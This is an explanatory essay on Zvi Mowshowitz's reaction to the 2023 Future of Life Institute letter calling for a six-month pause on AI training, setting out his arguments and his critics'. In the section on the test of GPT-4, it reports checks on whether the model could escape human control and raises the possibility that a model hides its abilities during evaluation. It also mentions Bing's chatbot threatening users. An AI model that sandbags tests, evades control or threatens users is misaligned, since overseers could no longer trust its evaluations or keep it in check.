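# Zvi Mowshowitz on the 2023 Open Letter Calling for a Six-Month AI Pause

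## What did the open letter ask for, and who is Zvi Mowshowitz?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest language model, about a week earlier. More than 30,000 people have signed the letter, though no pause followed. Zvi Mowshowitz, whom most of his readers call Zvi, answered the letter at length within days of its publication in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*. He was glad of the letter, unhappy with some of its wording and doubtful that a pause would happen. He also went through the arguments of its supporters and critics one at a time.

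### GPT-4 and the training run

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns to continue a passage by training on an enormous amount of text, which lets it answer questions, write code or draft a contract. Zvi's *AI #4*, a post on the launch, quotes OpenAI's account of testing the model on exams written for people, without training it specifically for them. The economist Bryan Caplan had already bet money on such tests. After ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, got a D on his exam, he bet that no AI would get A's on five of his last six exams by January 2029. Zvi reported in *AI #5* (2023) that GPT-4 got an A three months after the bet. Less than two weeks after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI added plug-ins that connect it to outside services, including a user's email.

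Developers produce a model of this kind in a training run, a long and expensive computation in which thousands of specialised chips process the text and adjust the model's numerical settings until it predicts the text well. They then fine-tune the model by having people rate its answers and adjusting it towards the ones those people prefer. After that, they test and release it, and other firms build products on it. The proposed pause covered only training runs for models more powerful than GPT-4, so OpenAI could have kept improving and selling GPT-4 throughout.

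### Publication and signatures

Five people founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, including the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The institute's staff wrote the letter. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023), they consulted the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several organisations that work on AI. The other signatories did not contribute to the text and learned of it when the institute asked them to sign.

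The letter is dated 22 March, but most readers first saw it a week later. Early on 29 March, Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, posted the text on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good). Kahn (2023) reported it in the magazine Fortune the same morning, in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The institute had meant to keep the letter under embargo. On LessWrong, a forum about clear reasoning and AI, a contributor explained in *The open letter* that an early post had been up for a few hours when a moderator returned it to draft for fear of breaking the embargo.

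Despite the embargo, someone shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready to verify signatures, and pranksters or ill-wishers entered the names of people who had not signed. A LessWrong commenter on *FLI open letter* thought the form did too little to prevent false names and recommended email verification. The institute held signatures back while it dealt with the problem, and a backlog built up.

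Kahn counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. The Future of Life Institute listed 27,565 in a PDF made on 5 May, and its website now shows 31,810, so nearly nine in ten signatures arrived in about the first six weeks. In its FAQ, the institute vouched for the names at the top of the list but not for the rest, so the prominent names are more reliable evidence of support than the total.

The signatories included Bengio, a Turing Award winner; Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI; the economist Daron Acemoglu; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; Elon Musk; and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. All five of the institute's founders signed, as did Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, and three research scientists at Google's DeepMind. The institute's list of prominent signatories has no executive from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, the companies with the most to pause. Neither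 OpenAI nor Google had commented when Kahn wrote. A spokesman for Anthropic said only that it was helpful that people were beginning to debate how to make AI safer.

### The demands, in order

The letter is about a page and a half long. It begins with a complaint that the laboratories are racing to build systems that not even their creators can understand, predict or reliably control. Four questions to the reader follow. Two are about propaganda and the automation of jobs, which are near-term harms, meaning damage from AI that falls short of catastrophe. The other two, about nonhuman minds that might replace us and about losing control of civilisation, concern existential risk, the risk that AI kills everyone or permanently takes control of the future from humanity.

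The difference matters for policy because a country that suffers a wave of fraud or unemployment can see what went wrong, pass laws and recover. Nobody would be left to correct a mistake after an extinction, so precautions against it have to work the first time. The institute's notes cite both *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others on the harms of ever larger language models, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that surpass their makers. Zvi thought conflating the two kinds of risk was one of the letter's main flaws.

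Before calling for the pause, the institute wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once they are "confident that their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable", and that the greater a system's possible effects, the more confident they should be. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit how fast they increased their computing power, to which the institute replied, "That point is now."

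The letter then asked for a pause of at least six months, starting immediately, on training anything more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. In the FAQ, the institute explained these conditions by saying that the companies would like to pause but feel pressure to keep going, because any company that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

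Kahn noticed that the letter neither defines a model's "power" nor gives a method of verification. The institute filled the first gap in part in its FAQ. Most researchers, it wrote, treat the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for the resulting model's power, so a pause could apply to every run above some threshold. A developer can estimate computation before a run begins, whereas the finished model's abilities are hard to foresee. But OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4, so somebody would first have had to get it from the company or guess. On verification, the FAQ does little more than repeat that the institute also wanted oversight of large pools of computing power.

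The letter said that if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium." It said nothing else about compulsion, including which governments would act, under what law or for how long. Zvi gave this fallback little weight. He treated the pause as an agreement among the organisations able to train a model beyond GPT-4 in the following six months, of which he counted four at most. His reading fits the order of the demands, since the letter asked the laboratories to act first, but it fits less well with the call for governments to step in soon afterwards if they did not.

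The laboratories were to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols with independent experts, and outside experts would audit and oversee those protocols. Systems that followed them should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial. The institute cites a precedent in a note: the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which AI systems must not "pose unreasonable safety risk". That requirement is milder, because a system can meet it and still leave reasonable doubt about its safety.

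The letter says research should meanwhile turn to making existing systems better behaved. The institute lists eight qualities, including accuracy, robustness and transparency. Systems should also be interpretable, meaning that people can follow their inner workings, and aligned, meaning that they pursue what their makers intend. The last quality is "loyal", a word the LessWrong contributor whose post was withdrawn objected to, saying it casts AI as a slave.

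The last demand is the broadest. Developers should work with policymakers to speed up the governance of AI, which at a minimum should include:

- new regulators that deal only with AI;
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large concentrations of computing power;
- watermarks and records of origin, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models;
- a system of auditing and certification;
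- legal liability for harm that AI causes;
- public money for technical safety research;
- institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption, especially to democracy.

The institute acknowledged in the FAQ that nobody could build all this in six months. It hoped the pause would help channel political will towards measures that would take longer, and on 12 April it published a paper of recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*.

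### What the letter left alone

The institute asked for a pause only from the very small group of developers able to train something larger than GPT-4. It wrote in the letter, and again in the FAQ, that it did not want to pause AI development in general. According to the FAQ, research could continue, and so could the use of every system already on the market. Much of the early argument was about things the institute had not proposed.

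The institute also denied that it was neglecting present harms. In the FAQ, it named discrimination, misinformation, the concentration of economic power, weapons and environmental damage, and mentioned its support for the European Union's AI Act and for arms control on autonomous weapons. The institute told people who thought general AI was hype that it might be wrong about how soon such systems would come, but that the consequences would be profound if it was right.

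The FAQ cites the 1970s, when biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, as evidence that scientists can stop and think. At a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, they prohibited some experiments and wrote safety rules for others, and the field went on to flourish. The letter's notes list human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics as other things society has halted. Society did not stop eugenics with a plan to resume it under better protocols, so Asilomar is a much closer model for the six-month pause the institute wanted.

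### Zvi and his post

Zvi writes a Substack newsletter called Don't Worry About the Vase and cross-posts it to LessWrong. While revising one of his AI posts, he told LessWrong readers to check Substack for the latest version until he could import it again.

When the letter came out, Zvi had only recently begun covering AI regularly. He remarked that he had started writing about it less than two months before. This is slightly inexact, since *AI #1*, his first weekly round-up, from February 2023, lists a handful of earlier pieces, including one about tricking ChatGPT on the day of its release. He began the round-ups when Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine Bing and the chatbot threatened some of its users. He told readers then that he was an amateur, that he would leave out most technical material, partly because he was not up to speed on it, and that there were better sources for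 anyone who wanted depth. He wrote for people who did not know LessWrong and its vocabulary. By the week of the letter, the round-up had 31 numbered parts, 22 of them mostly about new AI capabilities and seven mostly about safety.

Mowshowitz wrote his post on the letter in the last days of March 2023. In it he mentions the essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, published in *Time* on 29 March. He said in *AI #5* that he had covered the letter "earlier today". He was therefore writing within a day or two of the first news reports, while the institute was still sorting out its signatures.

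The post has ten parts. Zvi reproduces the whole letter because it is short, then discusses its substance under separate headings: the mixture of near-term and existential worries, what six months could achieve, what real safety protocols would look like, the burden of proof on new systems and the call for regulators. He then gives a favourable verdict. After that he lists supporters and, at much greater length, opponents, many of whom had written no more than a few posts on Twitter.

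Zvi found those opponents through the economist and blogger Tyler Cowen, whose case for pressing ahead with AI he had answered a few days earlier. Cowen was passing on every objection he could find, so the post covers a wide range of critics but mixes careful objections with throwaway ones. Zvi drily thanked Cowen for making sure he missed none, and complained that Cowen had not done more to separate them.

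Mowshowitz said he wrote quickly because of a "speed premium", meaning that an early answer would be worth more than a polished one. He closed by saying that "good thoughts now seem better than great thoughts next week". For the same reason, he noted only that Yudkowsky's essay called for far more than six months, and promised to discuss it in a second post the following week.

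## Was a six-month pause worth having, and could it have happened?

Zvi wanted the pause almost entirely for its symbolism and for the precedent it would set, which would make later pauses easier. He thought six months without a large training run would barely change the pace of AI or the danger from it. His case therefore depended on companies agreeing to a symbolic pause, and none did in 2023, although he thought they would give up little by doing so.

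### What six months would have delayed

His example was GPT-5, the model most people assumed OpenAI would train next. He did not know whether training had begun. Suppose OpenAI had planned to start in, say, April 2023, and the pause delayed it until October. Zvi presumed OpenAI would use the chips for GPT-4 in the meantime. Its staff would have kept gathering data and experimenting with fine-tuning, and outside developers would have kept connecting GPT-4 to other software. By October, OpenAI would have known how to train a better model than in April. Zvi guessed that the delayed GPT-5 would be almost six months of progress better than the earlier one, "GPT-5.2 or what not".

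A six-month pause would delay OpenAI by six months minus the progress it gained by waiting. If half a year of better data and methods is worth five months of progress, OpenAI ends up one month behind its old schedule. Zvi didn't give these figures, but he made the same argument in an interview for the Futurati Podcast, *Should we halt progress in AI?* According to the host's notes, he expected the pause to delay GPT-5's release by less than six months. Much of the easy progress lay in learning what GPT-4 could do and building better tools for it. OpenAI was also short of the capacity to serve GPT-4, so even if it had GPT-5, it might not have been able to offer it to the public immediately.

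The example's weak point is its assumption that OpenAI would learn nearly as much in those six months without GPT-5 as with it. Developers can find out from a larger model which of their methods stop working at that size, and a company would learn this later if it delayed training. Even so, six months is not long by the industry's standards. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that the company had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 to release it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

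Zvi accepted that if the pause would do little damage to progress, it would also do little for safety. He thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that a GPT-5 already in training would threaten humanity. He worried less about the training than about what people would attach to the model afterwards, such as plug-ins and other software that lets it act. The pause would not have restricted GPT-4's plug-ins.

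### Practice in cooperation

Zvi thought the main benefit of a pause would be showing the labs that they could act together. He wrote that the biggest barrier to coordination is often that nobody trusts the others to join in. If the labs keep one agreement, even an unimportant one, each has some reason to expect the next to hold.

This is why he did not mind starting "too early". He agreed with the physicist Jess Riedel that people who want coordination later should start coordinating now, and added, "When it isn't too early, it is already too late." Although that would justify a pause at any time if taken literally, companies do need months or years to agree on terms, audits and ways of checking on one another. If they start only when a model looks dangerous, it will already have been built while they are still negotiating. Altman, by contrast, said at the hearing that he expected OpenAI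 would at some point find something it did not understand and have to stop, but that he saw no reason to stop yet. A company that waited until then would have to decide on its own whether to stop, while its competitors kept going.

Zvi thought training was the most promising place to limit AI in the long term because so few organisations can do it. A large run is slow and expensive, and it needs a lot of specialised equipment, expertise and good data. The later steps are easy by comparison. He saw little hope of controlling what people built on top of GPT-4, and almost none for Llama, a Meta language model that had leaked onto the internet. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, made a similar case in an interview, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023). Very few companies make the chips, he said, and the data centres that house them use so much power that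 they are detectable from space. He compared controlling them to controlling plutonium and enriched uranium.

This argument seems to conflict with the GPT-5 example. If OpenAI can make nearly six months of progress without a new run, a limit on runs does not limit very much. Altman said in April 2023 that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways (BigDATAwire, *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models*, 2023). If he was right, a rule about size would gradually become less effective. Tegmark also expected that better software would eventually need far less hardware, which he found frightening. Zvi's two claims are consistent if the length of the pause matters. Developers can keep making progress for six months through tuning and tools, but over several years a ban on larger runs would hold back the models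 they have to tune. I find nothing in the events of 2023 that settles this, and Zvi hoped the pause would give people time to find other measures that might work.

### The test of GPT-4

Zvi had a recent example of a safety measure that achieved little but was still worth having. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human intentions. The centre tested whether the model could gain resources on its own and escape human control, and found that the versions it had could not. Barnes, writing for the centre, said it did not think current systems were capable enough to pose very large risks, but that this could change quickly.

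Zvi was glad of the test but thought it offered almost no protection. He called it "a dress rehearsal" and said it came too early, did too little and also came too late:

- It was too early because the final GPT-4 was substantially more capable than the version the centre tested, and the plug-ins came later still.
- It was too little because the testers' efforts to make GPT-4 act independently fell far short of what he expected the public to try within a week of release.
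- It was too late because, if GPT-4 had been dangerous enough for these tests to catch it, even training it would have been unsafe. It might also have recognised the test and hidden its abilities.

If he was right about the last point, a serious safety protocol needs checks before or during training as well as on the finished model. Altman made a similar point at the hearing. He wanted audits, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and standards that a model must pass before training, but he rejected a "calendar clock pause" and asked what the companies were supposed to do when the six months ran out. The institute answered that they should have spent the time writing those standards. The two sides disagreed less about the need for standards than about whether companies had to pause while the standards were written.

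Zvi thought a much better test would still cost a tiny fraction of the cost of training the model. He also thought it was not crazy to hope the labs could agree on protocols that made some real difference. But he thought protocols good enough for a large jump in capability would be very hard to get.

### What he would have worded differently

Zvi took both near-term harms and existential risk seriously, but he thought they needed very different responses and wished the institute had kept them apart. He was "very confident" that it had mixed them deliberately. His post explained that a pause in training was the only readily available step that would prepare for either. The notes on *Should we halt progress in AI?* give a blunter reason, that the institute wanted more people to sign. His view of the motive is a reasonable guess based on the text and the list of signatories.

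Zvi worried most about the burden of proof on new systems. The institute wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were "confident that their effects will be positive" and that the risks were manageable. Zvi would have required them to be certain only that people could contain the system and that it would not threaten humanity's existence. Developers could then have trained it, but they would have had to publish a robust assessment of its risks before releasing it.

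Under Zvi's rule, OpenAI could train a GPT-5 that it could reliably contain but that might put many translators out of work, as long as it published an assessment before release. Under the institute's rule, somebody would have to be confident that the benefits outweighed the lost jobs before the model existed and anyone could observe its effects. Zvi thought this was close to a ban in practice. It reminded him of American regulation of drugs and nuclear power, with an even heavier burden. He thought it was reasonable to want a full halt, "if not now then reasonably soon", but that anyone who wanted one should ask for it openly.

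His own sentence is open to a similar objection, because it requires certainty, which is a stricter standard than confidence. Nobody can be certain that a model they have not yet trained poses no existential risk. Elsewhere in the post, he asked only for many robust checks to establish that the risk was acceptably low. A developer might meet that standard, and his sentence would have been better if it had used it.

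Tegmark's later remarks suggest that Zvi had read the institute correctly. In September 2023, Tegmark told Albergotti that AI needed a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. Companies would have to wait until they had convinced experts that a system's benefits outweighed its risks. He expected such rules to pause some of the work then under way.

Zvi was resigned to the letter's call for new regulators. He thought the standard objections, that regulation goes wrong and stifles innovation, were usually accurate. But he also thought protection from existential risk might require slower innovation, and he was sure that some regulator was coming anyway. As he understood the plan, the laboratories would agree to pause and use the time to coordinate on safety protocols, and that momentum would then lead to the best available regulation.

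His overall verdict was favourable, and he was glad that people who wanted AI to slow down had finally said so. Some had kept quiet to avoid giving offence, and others because they feared the unilateralist's curse, the danger that whoever is most optimistic about a risky step will take it on everyone's behalf. He wished the institute had said more without lengthening the letter, but admitted he did not know how.

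### Would anyone have stopped?

Zvi thought a pause was unlikely but would have been "thrilled" by one. In *Should we halt progress in AI?*, he argued that companies take a long time to build momentum and that any of them were unlikely to give it up. But they were not moving as fast as they could. OpenAI had held GPT-4 back for months, and the founders of DeepMind and Anthropic had written an emphasis on safety into their charters. New models were very expensive to train and might bring only modest gains, so OpenAI might even welcome an excuse to wait. Companies could also make plenty of money from existing models. He pointed to nuclear non-proliferation, which had been moderately successful despite similar difficulties.

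Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, responded within days. Mollman (2023), in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*, reported an interview in which the interviewer asked Pichai why he could not simply email his engineers and tell them to pause. Pichai replied, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" He saw no effective way to do it without governments. This is the lack of trust that Zvi had described, but it is also a problem for Zvi's plan, in which the companies would act first, by themselves.

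Altman responded at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology event in April, saying that an earlier version of the letter had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. Gizmodo quotes his correction: "We are not, and won't for some time." On 16 May, he told the Senate that OpenAI had no plans to start training it in the next six months. In June, he said it was "nowhere close", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023).

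The institute's six months ended on 22 September, and the plans Altman described in May ran to mid-November. If his statements were accurate, the pause would not have delayed GPT-5, because there was no training run to stop. That fits Zvi's forecast of a small direct effect, at least at OpenAI, but it does not test his reasoning about redirected chips and a better model trained later. OpenAI's lack of a run also did nothing for trust between the companies, because OpenAI had promised its rivals nothing and outsiders could not easily check what it was doing. The Decoder noted that in February the bank Morgan Stanley had used Nvidia's financial data on chip sales to argue that GPT-5's training had already begun. Altman was also speaking only of GPT-5, whereas the institute had asked for a halt to training anything more powerful than GPT-4.

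Google did have a large run under way. In May, Google (2023) announced that Gemini, its next-generation model, was "still in training". The company did not say when the run had begun or how Gemini compared with GPT-4, so it is unclear whether the pause would have covered it. If it had, Google would have had to interrupt its main project for six months while OpenAI gave up nothing it had planned to do. Such an agreement would have been harder to reach than the one Zvi imagined, in which most of the delay fell on OpenAI.

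No laboratory paused. The institute's newsletter *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* reported this and added that the race had, if anything, intensified. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) that the companies acknowledged the dangers but were "unable or unwilling" to say when or how they might slow down. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had probably sped up, citing their vast investments in infrastructure. The institute had reason to stress the race because it was campaigning for regulation, but The Decoder, an outside publication, reached much the same judgment in *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, writing that the letter had "no impact on the pace of the industry".

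So Zvi's forecast was right, but it was an easy one to make. Tech Policy Press reported that Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, told the Senate hearing he had signed the letter to call attention to the problems and did not think a pause was realistic. Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause either. His main goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and he was overwhelmed by how well that had worked.

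Nobody can check whether a pause would have made later cooperation easier, because nobody tried one. Governments began to act without it. In September 2023, the Future of Life Institute cited Senate hearings, White House meetings and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI Act, though Marcus complained in the same release that no new laws had passed. The following March, Aguirre added an American executive order on safety testing, a declaration by 28 countries at a summit in Britain and the European Parliament's approval of the AI Act. The letter may have helped, but GPT-4 and ChatGPT were also alarming politicians. Zvi had expected the laboratories to coordinate first and regulation to build on what they had agreed. Instead, governments acted while the laboratories kept training, and the companies got no practice in pausing together.

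## Which objections did he accept, and which did he reject?

Zvi thought seven objections to the letter were reasonable, and he conceded most of them. He usually replied that they applied to a long or compulsory pause, while this one would be short and voluntary. That answers some critics well, but the institute had not asked only for a voluntary pause, and Zvi hoped that a first pause would make later ones easier.

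### Why people signed

The supporters whose reasons Zvi reported mostly feared extinction. Jaan Tallinn said on the BBC that this was why he backed the letter, and Max Tegmark played down the argument about jobs. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, signed because he thought it a step in the right direction. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, disagreed with parts of it but called it a good reality check. A LessWrong commenter who had helped advance the letter wanted it to create common knowledge, so that people would learn that many others feared whatever came after GPT-4 and that those others knew they were not alone.

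Other signatories had different reasons. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked some of the earliest ones about theirs for *Why They're Worried*, a paper they wrote for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. Thirty-seven people contributed, and the students interviewed 21.

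Almost none of the signatories interviewed had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read all of it. The interviewees signed to give companies an excuse to be cautious, to prod regulators or to get the public's attention. Most brought up lost jobs, and many talked about misinformation, fraud and the power of a few companies.

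The interviews come from student coursework with a small and skewed sample. About a quarter of the emails produced a contribution, and the interviews can't show what share of all signatories feared extinction. But they fit Zvi's guess that the institute had mixed near-term harms with existential risk to attract more people. James Koppel, a signatory whose main worry was extinction, told the students that the aim was to get "as many people on board as possible".

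### The objections he accepted

Zvi granted that regulation usually goes wrong, but he added that regulators are rather good at slowing progress, which helps if you want slower progress. He also agreed that governments could enforce a lasting ban only by doing terrible harm, through intrusive controls and protection for the leading companies. He had no idea how to avoid that, even if things went well. He did not consider this an objection to the initial six-month pause because, he said, governments would not be enforcing it.

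Zvi told people not to support the letter if they were almost certain that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at nearly any intellectual task, was far away. The economist Robin Hanson saw little risk from AGI and pointed out that only an indefinite pause could ensure safety. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, thought work on language models was a distraction that made AGI less likely, so she saw no reason to hinder it. Zvi noted that Yudkowsky had moved toward the opposite view after seeing what GPT-4 could do. Zvi himself made two more of the seven objections, to the mixing of risks and to the burden of proof.

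Critics also worried that a ban on training runs beyond GPT-4 would hold OpenAI back while weaker competitors caught up. They valued OpenAI's lead because a company well ahead of its rivals can stop to examine a dangerous model without losing first place. Zvi was not sure that OpenAI led in anything except consumer products, and he thought that a lead that six months could destroy "wasn't worth much". He also pointed out that a lead helps safety only if the leader would give it up at the right time. This last reply is the strongest, since nothing obliged OpenAI to give up its lead.

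### Barnett and the hardware overhang

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studied trends in AI, made the most careful case against the pause in a Twitter thread. His main worry was hardware overhang. During a ban on large training runs, chips would keep getting cheaper and researchers would keep finding more efficient methods. When the ban ended, companies could immediately train a model far larger than any before it. Barnett thought gradual progress was safer because researchers can test their safety methods on each slightly stronger model.

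The length of the ban matters a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training run a company can afford grows fourfold every year. The first run after a six-month ban would be twice as large as the one the company had postponed. After a ten-year ban, it would be about a million times as large. Barnett had in mind jumps of that size, which companies cannot normally make in a short time. This calculation assumes that companies keep buying chips during the ban, but a long ban might discourage investors.

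Zvi accepted that overhang was a danger of a long pause, but thought six months was too short for it to matter. On these numbers, he was right. But he wanted the first pause to lead to others, so overhang remains a drawback of his wider plan. He said there were no easy answers, and that the alternative to a pause was still a race at full speed.

Barnett also thought any delay should come later, when AI was closer to being dangerous. Zvi doubted that anyone would recognise that moment with confidence. Barnett clarified that he was not assuming a fixed supply of delay, and that delaying now might help people delay later, which is close to Zvi's argument that a pause would be useful practice. Barnett still expected the overhang to make later progress less gradual. Zvi noticed that Barnett had distinguished "quite bad" from "possibly net harmful", and said he was very sympathetic. Like Barnett,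 Zvi disliked signalling without substance, but he thought that carrying out a pause would have enough substance.

In autumn 2023, effective altruists held an online debate about pausing AI, and overhang was one of the main objections to a short pause. The organisers could not find anyone to defend the simple six-month version. By then, some supporters of a pause wanted to stop just before AI became dangerous, for as long as the leading companies kept their lead, and others wanted to wait until a regulator could examine each new model. Barnett replied that a pause might last for decades and then either collapse, causing a sudden jump in AI capabilities, or require more and more coercion.

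Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation Open Philanthropy, raised a related problem that October in *We're not ready*. He thought the world was far from ready for dangerous models, but feared that campaigners would get only a partial pause, with a temporary ban on large training runs but no limit on better algorithms, improvements after training or new hardware. Progress could then be very fast once the ban ended. The 2023 letter proposed almost exactly these terms. Zvi had found it reassuring that so much work would continue during the pause, because it meant the economic cost would be small, but Karnofsky thought the same work made the restart dangerous.

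No pause has taken place, so nobody has tested the objection. Barnett has since become more sceptical of the danger itself. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complained that people who predict catastrophe offer no standard argument for critics to respond to.

### The objections he rejected

Zvi had less patience with a second group of objections:

- **Weak marketing and the wrong signatories.** He thought neither told you whether the ideas were right.
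- **Missing detail.** The letter was too short for it. People who will sign only once they know and approve of every later step, he wrote, cannot coordinate at all.
- **Six months would achieve little.** He agreed, and did not see why that was a reason to oppose it.
- **A pause would be illegal.** Someone had told him loudly at a gathering that companies may not agree to pause or put anything ahead of their core business. He said this was simply false, and that if it were true it would be a strong argument for regulation.
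- **Nobody would ever coordinate.** OpenAI itself had written that AI companies would soon need to coordinate much more. In July 2026, as Zvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their employees' request for a way to control the pace of AI.

He dealt with the legal question too quickly. A company's directors can decide to be cautious, but competition law restricts some agreements between rivals to hold back their products, and he did not discuss that.

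Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, said that current safety work was sufficient and that governments should require transparency and audits but not impose a pause. Zvi called this combination a "grab bag". Daniel Eth, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, thought the organisers should have consulted that community first. Zvi replied that a draft would have leaked and that a two-month delay was too long.

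### Why six months, and when would it end?

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, was spending the year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety. He wrote in *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be* that one major human tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to make him support a pause, but he had four questions for the signatories.

Aaronson asked whether the same reasoning would have stopped the printing press, radio or the internet. Zvi answered with a "Big No", because his own concern was extinction, though he admitted that the letter's other worries invited the comparison. Aaronson also asked whether some signatories had been ridiculing GPT as a stupid machine a week before they discovered that it was dangerous. Both men thought that people who feared extinction could easily answer that they were worried because GPT-4 had impressed them.

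Aaronson didn't understand why the pause should last six months until an academic friend explained why he had signed the letter. Researchers had written papers about ChatGPT's safety problems, GPT-4's release had made the papers obsolete, and the researchers feared the same would happen with GPT-5. Aaronson concluded that six months was just long enough to get papers into conferences. Zvi found this too cynical even for him. He thought six months was a reasonable guess, because six weeks would achieve nothing and nobody would agree to six years.

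The hardest of the four was when it would be safe to resume. Aaronson expected Yudkowsky's followers to say that developers should wait until people could explain mathematically why an AI would do nothing bad. Zvi's weaker condition was many robust checks showing that the system was nowhere near the dangerous thresholds. Nobody had such checks in March 2023, and his answer gives no reason to expect that developers would have them within six months. If they did not, they would have to resume without the checks or extend the pause, and he did not say which he would choose.

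Aaronson could not see how training GPT-5 would lead to his children's deaths, and thought the story had too many gaps. Zvi did not think it likely either, but he wanted the companies to practise cooperating before a more dangerous model existed. Aaronson's questions do not really address that reason.

### Cowen on politics and China

Tyler Cowen replied mostly with questions in *The permanent pause?* (2023), a post on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He thought few people would object to most of the safeguards the institute proposed, but he asked whether regulation worked well even in simpler fields and how the signatories expected Congress to cope, given its record on the debt ceiling. He also raised the issue of hostile foreign powers. He recalled a Washington saying that nothing is as permanent as the temporary, and took the lack of practical recommendations as evidence that the signatories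 were not very good at predicting the future.

Zvi compared this to refusing to call for a ceasefire until everyone had agreed on the later trade treaties. He added that if governments need a long time to act, they should start sooner. He thought the saying about temporary measures was irrelevant because the pause was not a government programme. To Cowen's complaint on Twitter that the pause would not be a winner in American politics, he replied, "No one is suggesting this first step would be enforced politically."

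The institute had asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly, and Zvi had quoted that request in his own post. Aaronson read the proposal as a moratorium "by government fiat if necessary", and Reason, a libertarian magazine, also highlighted the demand. Some signatories cared more about government than about the companies. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, told Struckman and Kupiec, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will."

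Zvi was defending only the part of the institute's proposed pause that he wanted. This mattered once the companies declined, because a pause then required government action, and the drawbacks of enforcement that he had set aside would apply from the start.

Cowen (2023) made a better argument in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, one that did not depend on enforcement. He predicted that merely announcing a voluntary pause would attract attention from Congress and regulators, and that politicians might then extend it indefinitely. Zvi could hardly deny the first prediction, since he wanted the pause to build momentum towards regulation. Congress held hearings even without a pause. Nobody knows whether politicians would have let a pause expire.

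Cowen also asked whether you can stop progress and still improve safety testing. Zvi did not answer. Opponents of a pause raised the issue again in the autumn debate, arguing that safety researchers need advanced models to experiment on. A few such researchers said at the time that they still had plenty to study in GPT-4, which suggests that a six-month pause would not have held back their work much.

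On LessWrong, a commenter complained that Zvi had "totally ignored" the danger of China gaining an insurmountable advantage. He had mentioned China twice, but only in passing. He answered more fully on the Futurati Podcast. According to the host's notes in *Should we halt progress in AI?*, he said that American export controls and the Communist Party's tight grip had left China substantially behind, and that it would not catch up in six months. He also doubted that China wanted a race. He said it needed AI mainly because everyone else had it, so it might welcome a moratorium.

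*Even The Politicians Thought the Open Letter Made No Sense*, an account of a 2023 Senate hearing, quotes the Republican senator Mike Rounds, who thought it riskier to pause "while our competitors leap ahead of us". Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told Rounds that a pause would be close to impossible and that it was unclear how anyone would use the time.

Zvi's answer is good enough for a single six-month pause if he was right about the size of the gap, because a rival more than six months behind would still be behind at the end. But each further pause would use up more of the lead, and his argument would then depend on China's willingness to join. The notes include his reasons for thinking it might, but no evidence that the Chinese government had shown any interest.

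### Present harms

Zvi wrote that the institute's mention of near-term harms was a "peace offering" that few people who really cared about those harms would accept. His examples included Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote the *Stochastic Parrots* paper that the institute had cited.

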